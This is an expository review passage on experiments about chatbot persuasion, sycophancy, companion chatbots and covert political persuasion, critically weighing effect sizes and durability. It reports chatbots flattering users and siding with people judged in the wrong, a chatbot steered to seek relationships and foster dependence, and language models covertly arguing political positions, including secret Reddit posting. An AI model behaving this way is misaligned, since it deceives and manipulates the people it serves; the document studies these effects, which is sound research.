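In *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), Italian adults talked to one of four models once a week for four weeks, always about the same topic: climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation. After each ten-turn conversation, participants rated how much it had changed their opinion and how firmly they held their original arguments. They also said how much of an imaginary €100 they would keep rather than give to a relevant charity.

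Such data can show whether a fourth conversation seems to affect people as much as the first, and whether the same people report a change every week. Because the researchers assigned the models at random, they can also compare the models. But the study can't show how much four conversations change opinion, or how long a change lasts, because it had no group that skipped the conversations or talked about something else.

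Suppose a woman rates the change in her opinion at 20 out of 100 every week for four weeks. Her opinion may have moved four times, or she may be describing the same change each time. She may have moved back between sessions, or changed her mind because of news of a heatwave. If her ratings fell from week to week, that could mean that the models ran out of new arguments or that she got bored with the question.

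The people who stayed were also unusual. Of 2,644 people who registered, 814 completed all four conversations, and the researchers kept 770 of them, or 29% of those who registered. People who found the conversations irritating or unconvincing were presumably more likely to leave. The conversations differed from ordinary chats too, because the interface encouraged participants to challenge the model, and the model had hidden instructions to point out fallacies in their arguments.

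*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) also followed people through a month of repeated conversations. A measure of their agreement with the AI rose from 20.9% at the start to 28.5% in week four, while a measure of their independent thinking stayed at about 7%. The paper concludes in its full title that the conversations built "no lasting discernment skills". People may therefore come to accept a chatbot's judgements more readily without getting better at making their own. However, the rise in agreement could also mean that participants had learned what to expect from the exercise.

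A better test would randomly assign people to have one conversation about a topic, four conversations about it, or four conversations about an unrelated topic. Everyone would rate the same statements every week and again some months later.

### Why some effects last longer

| What the conversation changed | Immediate effect (points) | Later measurement | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in a conspiracy theory | 16.8 | 2 months | Nearly all |
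| Views on British policies | About 9 | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| Support for a US candidate | Up to about 4 | 1 month | About a third |
| Confidence in a political view | About 4 | 10 to 21 days | Still detectable |
| Belief in a theory the model promoted | 13.6 | Same session, after a correction | None |

The conversations about conspiracy theories and British policies were both eight to nine minutes long, so length can't explain why the effect on conspiracy beliefs lasted while most of the effect on policy views faded.

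One possible explanation is that conspiracy theories are claims of fact, while views on policies and candidates also depend on values. Facts do matter to the immediate effect. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) removed possible causes one at a time in two experiments with 2,193 people. Debunking still worked when participants knew that the AI wanted to change their minds, when its replies were half as long, and when it sent a single message instead of having a conversation. The effect weakened substantially only when they told the model to persuade without facts and evidence. Facts can also have lasting effects outside conversations. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) reports a durable change in beliefs about election fraud after people received a large amount of factual information.

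The British conversations also worked largely through factual claims, yet most of their effect was gone in a month. How long an effect lasts may depend more on the role the facts play in a person's view. If a man thinks the 9/11 attacks were an inside job because burning jet fuel can't melt steel, learning that steel weakens long before it melts removes his reason. A fact about rent caps is one consideration among many, so he can forget it without noticing any gap in his views. Researchers could test this by having a model discuss one subject, such as vaccines, with participants and then tracking their factual beliefs and their policy views.

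The messages people see after a conversation could also affect how long its effects last. American voters in the autumn of 2024 heard from both campaigns every day, which would weaken a small shift towards either candidate. The correction experiments show how quickly an opposing argument can work. A single conversation also lacks the reinforcement found on X, where people who switched the algorithm on followed new accounts that kept sending them posts from the same side. Yet the British experiments covered 707 issues, and most people probably heard little about many of them in the following month. If effects on those obscure issues faded as fast as effects on prominent ones, forgetting would be a better explanation than opposing messages.

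Some of the apparent fading may come from participants who shifted their first answers to please the researchers and no longer did so a month later. The measured immediate effect would then be too high, and the estimated share that lasted too low. The previous section raised the possibility that such demand effects made up 40% of the immediate effect in the British experiment. If so, the 3 or 4 points that remained would be roughly two-thirds of the real effect.

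Memory could have the opposite influence, because people who remember the answer they gave straight after the conversation may repeat it to be consistent, even if their belief has drifted back. A control group doesn't solve this problem, because the gap between the groups will remain if both repeat their earlier answers. Few people will remember a number on a 100-point scale for two months, but someone may well remember telling an AI that she no longer believed her theory. Costello, Rabb and colleagues consider it implausible that participants would still be trying to please the researchers after one or two months, but participants could still be repeating an answer they first gave for that reason.

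Memory is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the British participants had also given an earlier answer, and most of the effect on them still faded. The follow-ups on new events avoid the problem, since people had no earlier answer to repeat, but their results were mixed. They are also a harder test, because a person can give up one theory about Kirk and still suspect a plot behind the next shooting. Researchers could check more directly by asking a random half of participants the question only at the follow-up, not straight after the conversation. If the effect two months later were just as large in that half, remembered answers could not be producing it.

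## Agreeable and companion chatbots: firmer views and the wish for more

The chatbots in the previous two sections mostly argued for a position, but a chatbot can also influence people by agreeing with what they already think or by being pleasant company. Language models tend to agree with their users and flatter them, which researchers call sycophancy. It arises partly because developers train models on people's ratings of replies, and people like to hear that they are right. Since these chatbots don't argue for a position, researchers look for other effects, such as users holding their views more firmly or wanting more to keep using the chatbot.

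### Agreement about politics

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. The first covered gun control and had 1,083 American participants in four groups, which Hedrih (2026) describes in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. One group talked to GPT-4o with no special instructions, one to a version that affirmed their views, and one to a version that questioned them. A control group chatted about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

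Short conversations with the agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while conversations with the disagreeable ones had the opposite effect. People who talked to an agreeable chatbot also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. People saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased.

The third experiment separated facts from validation. One-sided facts produced most of the effect on extremity and certainty, while validation made the conversations more enjoyable. As in the persuasion experiments, new information could explain why people's views became firmer even if their preferences stayed the same. It may also explain why these conversations strengthened people's views while GPT-4's attempts to reinforce beliefs, described in the previous section, had little or no detectable effect,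 though the two projects also used different models, topics and instructions.

Agreement can mislead even without false claims. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking a chatbot whether films are getting longer, or whether they are getting shorter. Either question is likely to get an affirming answer. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 60% chance that films are getting longer, and assumes that the chatbot agrees with 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. When it agrees with her, she should become more confident:

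0.6 × 0.8 / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) ≈ 86%

If it actually agrees with 90% of claims, whether they are true or false, its agreement carries no information and she should have stayed at 60%. People who think an agreeable chatbot is unbiased are likely to make this mistake.

### Who was right in a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied advice about personal conflicts. They first gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

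In three experiments, 2,405 people got advice that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In two, they imagined a dilemma and read a reply. In the other, they recalled a real quarrel and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The table shows how much higher or lower their answers were, on scales from 1 to 7, after approving advice than after disapproving advice.

| Experiment | People | Felt in the right | Willing to repair the relationship | Would use the adviser again |
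|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, friendly or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.83 |
| Imagined dilemma, adviser labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.96 |
| Live chat about a real quarrel | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.61 |

The live-chat effects were about 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3 standard deviations, judging by the published confidence intervals. Neither a friendly tone nor the adviser's label detectably changed the effects on people's judgement of the quarrel. When participants wrote to the other person in the dilemma, 75% of those given disapproving advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those given approving advice.

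These effects are large, but they measure the difference between the effects of approving and critical chatbots. For the live chats, Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint reports that the researchers instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. Much of the difference could therefore come from criticism making people more apologetic. The researchers had no neutral group, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval.

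The wish to use the chatbot again has a similar problem, because most people would rather return to an adviser who supports them than to one who has just called them unreasonable, and they could have had that preference before they used the chatbot. Participants also stated their intentions right after the advice, and nobody recorded whether they came back.

### Three weeks of agreement

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to an agreeable, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. They made the neutral version by adding a second step that removed affirming phrases from its replies. People with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

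Close friends and family remained people's first choice for advice, but the preference for them over the chatbot was 0.37 points smaller on a 7-point scale (0.19 standard deviations) with the agreeable version than with the neutral one. This difference appeared early and persisted. If agreement had gradually made people want AI advice more, the difference should have kept growing. People may instead have learned in the first few conversations that the agreeable chatbot was pleasant to talk to.

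People with the agreeable chatbot were also less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7), although they spent about as much time with others. The study's title attributes this difference to sycophancy, but the neutral chatbot might have raised satisfaction instead. The group without a chatbot didn't answer the weekly surveys that measured satisfaction, so neither group's score can be compared with theirs.

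Several effects from the earlier experiments didn't reappear. People who used the agreeable version were no more certain of their perspective than those who used the neutral one, and didn't rate themselves detectably higher against the average person. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, a single agreeable conversation about a conflict didn't increase blame of the other person or reduce willingness to see their side. This supports the suspicion that criticism produced part of the gap Cheng and colleagues found, though they measured different outcomes.

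Another 500 people had short chats with all three versions, unlabelled and in random order, and chose which one to continue with. They chose the agreeable version 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

### Heavy use of ChatGPT

People may also come to depend on a chatbot's company. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this in an experiment run by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

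People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the study lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and socialising less, even after the researchers adjusted for the starting levels of most of these measures. But participants chose how long to use it, and their daily averages ranged from 1 minute to nearly 28, so people who became lonelier for other reasons may have talked to it more. Randomly assigning participants a voice or a topic doesn't rule this out, because they still chose how long to use it.

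Self-selection also affects the comparison between voice and text. At the same amount of daily use, people assigned to a voice scored 0.03 to 0.04 points lower on a loneliness scale from 1 to 4, and 0.07 to 0.11 lower on a dependence scale from 1 to 5, than those assigned to text. But the voices led people to talk for longer, an average of 5.6 and 6.2 minutes versus 4.4 for text. Someone who talks for five minutes is therefore a fairly light user in a voice group but a fairly heavy one in the text group, so comparing the two brings back self-selection.

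Loneliness fell slightly over the study, but there was no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain the fall. They also first measured dependence after a week of use, so any increase during that week would not be detected.

### Liking and wanting

People might use a chatbot more each week because their preferences have changed, or only because they have discovered that it is good. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers can measure how much people enjoy the chatbot (liking) separately from how much they want to keep using it (wanting).

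Suppose a man starts talking to a companion chatbot every evening, and each week he enjoys the conversations less but misses them more when he can't have them. What he has learned about their quality doesn't explain this, because if he wanted them only for enjoyment, he should want them less as he enjoys them less. More likely, past use has changed what he wants, as in the model of habit formation on social media. To meet the first section's test, he would also have to choose the chatbot over options he used to prefer.

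Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, looked for such a split. They used Llama 3.1, an openly available model from Meta, and varied how far it sought a relationship with the user. As a language model works out a reply, it represents the text as long lists of numbers. The researchers found a fixed list, called a steering vector (v), that shifts those numbers (h) towards warmer and more personal replies:

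steered h = h + λv

They used five values of λ, from −1 (cold and formal) through 0 (the unchanged model) to +1 (the most relationship-seeking, with jokes, displays of emotion and claims of lived experience). Written instructions can also make a model warmer, but users can undo this by asking the model to act differently. In tests, such requests shifted models with written instructions by about 4 points on a 10-point scale, but shifted the steered model by less than 0.25 points.

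A sample of 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned people to emotional or political topics, and to a model with or without memory of earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had one session and answered questions again about a month later.

The study measured liking by asking people after each conversation how engaging and likeable the model was. It measured wanting by asking them each week how sad they were that the week's conversations were over, and at the end how likely they were to seek AI companionship in future. People could also spend extra time saying goodbye to the model. The table compares the versions with λ above 0 to those with λ below 0, on scales from 0 to 100.

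| Measure | Average lead of the relationship-seeking versions | Over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | 7.4 | Lead fell from 11 to 4 |
| Helpful | 0.2 (not detectable) | Little change |
| Feeling understood | 10.3 | Fell for all versions, faster for warmer ones |
| Sadness at the end of the week | 6.0 | Rose for all versions, slightly faster for warmer ones |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship | 5.8 | Measured before and at the end |

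The effects generally peaked at a moderate λ of 0.5, and people found the warmest version less appealing. Kirk and colleagues also tested 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and estimated that the median 2025 model was about as relationship-seeking as their own model at λ = 0.28. Despite the stronger wish for companionship, the relationship-seeking versions had no detectable effect on emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, −0.05 to 0.05) or on social health.

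Warmth and agreement are hard to separate in these results because the steering vector also made the model more sycophantic. People may partly have missed being agreed with. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) found a similar link between warmth and sycophancy in models trained to be warm.

### How far wanting and liking came apart

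Kirk and colleagues conclude that wanting separated from liking. The trends point that way, but liking fell only slightly. Over 20 sessions, engagingness ratings fell by about 3 points for the relationship-seeking versions and rose by nearly 4 for the colder ones, so more than half of the narrowing between them came from people finding the colder versions more engaging.

The relationship-seeking versions were also still more engaging at the end. Their users could therefore have been more interested in future companionship because they enjoyed the chatbot more, without any change in taste. Beliefs may have contributed too, because these users saw the model as much more like a friend (by 14.5 points) and became somewhat more inclined to think AI can be conscious.

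Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week. By then "finished this week" meant finished for good, so the question was now about a bigger loss. People might have given the same answer in the first week if the researchers had told them access was about to end.

The goodbye task does not rely on people's reports of their feelings, but its results are mixed. After a month, 44% of people chose to say goodbye, and the odds of doing so were about twice as high as for people who had only one session. However, people were not detectably more likely to say goodbye to the relationship-seeking versions as a group than to the colder ones, because many users of the coldest version also said goodbye.

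The researchers also classified each person by whether their liking and wanting had risen or fallen. In 23% of people, wanting rose while liking fell. That share isn't alarming on its own, since it would be 25% if each measure were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the other. The comparison between randomly assigned versions is more informative. The pattern was roughly 4 percentage points more common with a relationship-seeking version than with a colder one, or about one extra person in 23. Combining a relationship-seeking model with emotional topics increased this to about one extra person in 11. This is the study's best evidence that the chatbot changed what some people wanted, though it still depends partly on what they said in the final week.

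### When access ends

The researchers took their last measurements in the main experiment at the final session, so they can't tell whether the wish for companionship faded afterwards. They surveyed the single-session group about a month later, and by then the relationship-seeking versions had no detectable effect on that wish. One session may have been too little to create it, or it may have appeared and then faded. The researchers can't tell which, because the two groups differed in how much they had used the model and how long they had been without it when they answered, and people were not randomly assigned between the groups.

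A follow-up study would have to account for the chatbots people already use. A third of the participants had used AI for company or emotional support in the previous year, mostly general-purpose products such as ChatGPT. They could therefore switch to a similar chatbot as soon as the study ended, and continued use might sustain a wish for more that seemed to last. Researchers could pay a random half of participants to avoid all chatbots for a month after the study, then offer everyone the same choice between a warm chatbot, a formal one and an hour with a friend. If people who had used the warm version still chose it more often after a month without chatbots, that would be much stronger evidence that their preferences had changed.

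## Eight weeks of covert persuasion, and the dispute over small effects

People who would never agree to debate politics with a chatbot may still ask one about taxes, and it could use such questions to argue a case without having to win their attention first. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how much this would change people's minds. They built their own chatbot and randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a version that argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. The second group used an unmodified chatbot. The third group also used the unmodified chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation.

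Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes/no question about the policy. The single overt conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots can't force people into such conversations.

The participants don't seem to have been unusually hard to persuade, since the 21 points is close to the 20.3 that Chen and colleagues found in 2026 for chatbots arguing about college fees. The estimate of the covert effect is small but imprecise. If the groups were equal in size and people's earlier answers correlated with their later ones at 0.8, its 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.02 to 0.09. That would rule out anything near 0.36, but not zero or an effect twice the estimate.

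The comparison also favours the overt conversation in two ways. First, it came at the end, so its effect had less time to fade, while some covert arguments may have been weeks old. In the British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 40% of the effect remained after a month. If covert arguments came at a steady rate and faded that fast, about half of their combined effect would have remained at the end of the eight weeks. Fading could therefore explain a twofold difference but not a tenfold one. Second, people in the overt conversation knew which answer the chatbot was arguing for, and some may have given that answer because they thought it was expected. Subtracting 0.13 standard deviations, de Quidt and colleagues' average bound for such demand effects, still leaves 0.23, almost seven times the covert effect.

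### Low exposure or weak arguments

The average of 0.034 covers everyone with the covert chatbot, including any who never mentioned the policy. If one person in ten raised it, that average would mean those people moved by 0.34, nearly as much as people in the overt conversation. If everyone raised it, the covert arguments had very little effect even on people who encountered them. The study's abstract doesn't report how often the topic arose. The difference matters because exposure could grow as people ask chatbots about more of their lives.

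Secrecy probably did not make the arguments less persuasive. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling people about a chatbot's persuasive purpose made it less persuasive. People may also resist a chatbot less than they resist a person. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes experiments in which participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. The others, who thought they were talking to an AI, argued back less and changed their minds more.

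A covert persuader is at a clear disadvantage because it has to deal with whatever the user asked and can probably fit in only a point or two, while an overt persuader can spend the whole conversation on its case. Chatbots that make more factual claims tend to be more persuasive, so a few short arguments may be too little to change the user's mind.

The design allows a fair test of these explanations. If the covert chatbot behaved like the unmodified one until a participant brought up the policy, its arguments can't have affected who brought it up. Researchers could therefore compare the people in each group who raised the topic at least once without losing the benefit of random assignment. If a tenth of participants did, each group would have about 105 such people, enough to detect an effect of about 0.23 standard deviations if the analysis also used participants' earlier answers. Comparing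 people who raised the topic often with people who raised it rarely would bring back self-selection.

### Why persuasion might rarely matter

The result fits a view that political scientists call minimal effects, which holds that attempts to persuade the public usually change very little. Part of the argument is that people choose what to pay attention to. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) divide persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Survey experiments pay people to receive the message. To see what happens outside a survey, the researchers ran an advertisement on Meta's platforms offering people $1 to talk with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Even if the conversation moved each of them by 0.36 standard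 deviations, the average shift among everyone who saw the advertisement would be only 0.003 standard deviations.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. He argues that getting someone's attention is difficult and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. The last claim is less convincing for policy views, since Velez and colleagues changed people's existing views substantially through an overt conversation that opposed them.

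The next part of the argument is that rival messages cancel out, because competing campaigns can use the same language models and a voter who hears from one side will probably hear from the other. Costello and colleagues showed that a second conversation can reverse the effect of the first. But messages cancel only if they reach the same people with similar force, and someone who asks a chatbot a question may never hear the opposing case.

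Field experiments also provide direct evidence that campaign contact rarely persuades voters. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Joshua Kalla, who also worked on the eight-week experiment, and David Broockman analysed 49 field experiments on contact such as doorstep visits, phone calls and mail. Their best estimate of the average effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections was zero. Exceptions included contact long before election day, but those early effects faded. Television and online advertising is not much more persuasive. A study that Aldahoul and Ibrahim use as a benchmark estimated that campaign advertisements move a candidate's favourability by 0.049 points on a five-point scale and vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, though the effect on vote choice was indistinguishable from zero.

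This evidence is strong for choices between a Democrat and a Republican, where most voters have a party and know a good deal about both candidates. It is less relevant to economic policies that voters have hardly thought about, which may be where chatbots have the most influence.

Experts also expect effects to shrink outside surveys. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how well a video that had worked in their experiment would work as an unskippable YouTube advertisement. The median guess was 14% of the survey effect, with a range from 1% to 60%.

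Chen and colleagues estimated that a campaign would pay $48 to $74 to win a vote with chatbots and $100 with advertisements. They used the lowest guess for the advertisements but assumed that the chatbots would lose none of their effect outside the survey. With the median guess of 14%, the advertisements would cost only about $7 per vote, so the comparison gives little reason to think that chatbots are cheaper. The researchers acknowledge that they may have overstated how well the chatbots would work, because people recruited through Meta engaged with the chatbots differently from paid survey participants.

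### Chatbots in the 2026 midterms

The November 2026 elections to the US Congress gave campaigns a chance to use these systems on real voters. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues there is no sign that doing so worked. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that and lost heavily. He adds that if the advertisements had won over many voters late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

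The election results are weak evidence about how persuasive AI is. An advertisement made with AI can't answer a viewer's objections as a chatbot can. Polls miss for many reasons, and a four-point error in one direction could easily hide a one-point gain in the other. If the advertisements had changed minds in September, the polls in late October would already have included the effect.

Campaigns also used language-model chatbots to text voters directly, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). The chatbots work from approved material and can hold thousands of conversations a day. Some chatbots only record what voters care about, while others try to change their minds. One of the candidates using them was Ace Parsi, a Democrat in West Virginia who told CBS he was "personally pretty against AI".

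According to Tadepalli, one campaign reported that 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied to its chatbot, and that 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. Out of 100,000 voters, that would be 1,700 replies and between 170 and 340 long conversations. This supports the argument about attention, but it comes from a single campaign and doesn't show whether the chatbot persuaded the people who replied.

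Tadepalli also cites foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT. None of the five in OpenAI's first report on such operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far campaigns spread. These were early attempts with older models, and OpenAI could report only the operations it had caught, which may have been the clumsier ones.

*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an article for the research organisation Forethought, also gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world impact than to the experiments. But it describes one case in which covert persuasion seemed to work outside a laboratory. Researchers in Zurich secretly used a language model to post on a Reddit forum where people ask others to change their minds, and its accounts ranked around the 98th percentile of users at changing minds. The forum's readers had already chosen to hear opposing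 arguments, so the case doesn't contradict the claim that attention is the main obstacle.

Voters who ask a chatbot their own questions are also already paying attention to it, so nobody has to persuade them to open a text message or watch an advertisement. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) reports that campaigns are learning to influence what chatbots say about candidates. Jordan Haines of Run for Something, a liberal-leaning group that recruits candidates, said campaigns have more control over this than they realise. A single website can also reach many voters through chatbots. Werdmuller's *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (2026) reports *Washington Post* tests in which ChatGPT cited the Ballot Brief, an AI-built site controlled by one man, in 22% of its answers to questions about the election, and Microsoft's Copilot cited it in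 75%. The tests did not measure whether the citations changed anyone's vote.

### How small effects could add up

Some researchers argue that an effect can be small in an experiment and still matter a great deal. In 1985 the psychologist Robert Abelson calculated that differences in skill between baseball batters explain only about a third of 1% of the variation in whether a player gets a hit on a given turn at bat. Over a season of several hundred turns, the better batter's advantage becomes obvious. In 2022 Friedrich Götz and colleagues argued more broadly for the importance of small effects in psychology, partly because they can accumulate over time and across large populations. If a chatbot argues with its users every week for years, its total effect might be larger than the one measured over eight weeks.

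Small effects can also matter without accumulating if one system pushes many people in the same direction. Velez and colleagues' covert chatbot argued against whatever each person believed, so it pushed supporters and opponents of the policy in opposite directions. A company or government that controlled a popular chatbot could push everyone the same way. Werdmuller cites a survey in which 42% of American adults said they use AI to ask questions. If a chatbot raised one side's support among them by 1 percentage point in a two-way vote, and nobody else changed, that side's overall share would rise by 0.42 points and its lead by 0.84. That would decide only a very close vote, but rival campaigns might not notice the shift in time to respond.

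It isn't clear that ordinary chatbots exert a push like this. Aldahoul and Ibrahim found that models instructed to argue for a side persuaded voters, but that a model's own political leaning had no detectable effect. They had set in advance the smallest effect that would be of interest, and their estimate was precise enough to rule it out. In Potter and colleagues' study, models without such instructions moved voters slightly towards Biden, but the models' leanings may not have caused the shift. There is therefore more reason to worry about a chatbot that somebody has deliberately slanted than about one with a mild leaning of its own.

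People also influence one another, which an experiment comparing individuals can miss. Suppose that every shift in a person's opinion moves the people around her by 30% as much on average, and that they influence others in the same way. If everyone used the covert chatbot, a direct effect of 0.034 standard deviations would grow to:

0.034 / (1 − 0.3) ≈ 0.049

The experiment would measure only about 0.034, because most participants' friends and relatives were presumably not using the covert chatbot. Those friends might also have pulled participants back towards their old opinions, and that pull would be weaker if the friends' opinions had shifted too. Nobody has measured the 30% figure for political arguments from chatbots. If the true figure were 5%, the direct effect would grow only to 0.036.

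### How much survives from one period to the next

The comparison with baseball is imperfect because a change in opinion can fade, while a player's hits stay in the season's total. In a reply to Götz and colleagues, Farid Anvari and others argued that researchers shouldn't assume small effects will accumulate, because other processes can counteract them. For example, people can get used to a message and stop responding to it. Anyone who claims an effect will grow therefore needs to explain why those processes won't cancel it.

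A simple calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose a chatbot moves opinion by 0.03 standard deviations in each period, and a share r of the accumulated shift survives to the next one. After n periods, the total is:

total shift = 0.03 × (1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹)

| Share that survives each period | After 12 periods | After 60 periods | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.36 | 1.80 | No limit |
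| 90% | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 40% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

With full retention, twelve periods of covert persuasion have the same effect as one overt conversation. If half is lost each period, the total never exceeds 0.06 standard deviations. The growth in the first row can't continue indefinitely, since a shift of 1.8 standard deviations would put the median person above 96% of the original population.

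Most measured values of r for policy views are near the bottom of the table. The British figure was about 40% after a month. In a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot moved opinion on immigration by 0.363 points on a five-point scale, and 0.206 points (57%) remained after five weeks. If a period lasts about a month, at these rates the total would level off between 0.05 and 0.07. Debunked conspiracy beliefs hardly recovered over two months, so an effect on beliefs like those could come much closer to the first row. Retention might also be high if the influence changes what people see afterwards, as when X's algorithm led people to follow new accounts.

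The eight-week experiment's 0.034 is the total effect over all eight weeks, so twelve such periods would last almost two years. If effects fade to 40% of their original size in a month, only about 18% remains after eight weeks, and the accumulated effect can't rise much above 0.04. If effects didn't fade, it would reach 0.41 after twelve periods.

Both calculations assume that the chatbot is as effective in the twelfth period as in the first. It might run out of new arguments, as may have happened in the experiment with repeated slanted searches. But people may also remember an argument better if they hear it every few weeks than if they hear it once, in which case the retention figures from single conversations would be too low.

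### Evidence that could settle the dispute

The most direct test would run the covert chatbot for much longer and measure attitudes regularly. After two periods, the total effect would be 0.06 if all of it lasted and 0.045 if half faded each period. By the first section's formula, detecting that difference of 0.015 would take about 70,000 people per group. After twelve periods, the difference would be 0.30, and about 175 people per group would be enough. A long study with a few thousand people would therefore be far more informative than a short one with tens of thousands, as long as most participants in the long study stayed until the end.

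Researchers could also switch a random half of the covert group to the unmodified chatbot partway through. If those people's attitudes returned to the control group's level within weeks, the influence would depend on constant repetition. If they didn't, the first two rows of the table would be more realistic. The follow-up would need large groups or a long first phase, because most studies can't detect half of a 0.034 effect.

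Testing whether a chatbot's influence spreads between people requires giving access to whole towns or workplaces instead of to individuals. If social influence matters, people in those places who never use the chatbot should also change their views, and the total effect should be larger than an experiment on scattered individuals would predict. If effects are minimal, non-users' views should change little or not at all.

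Researchers could gather evidence from changes in commercial chatbots without deceiving participants. In the *Washington Post*'s tests, Anthropic's Claude at first relied on established non-profit voter guides and later began linking frequently to the Ballot Brief. Researchers who had surveyed Claude users before and after such a change could compare them with users of a chatbot whose sources had stayed the same. Users choose their chatbots, so the two groups would already differ, but a sudden divergence after the change would be hard to explain by self-selection alone. Records of what people asked would also show how many had encountered the new source.
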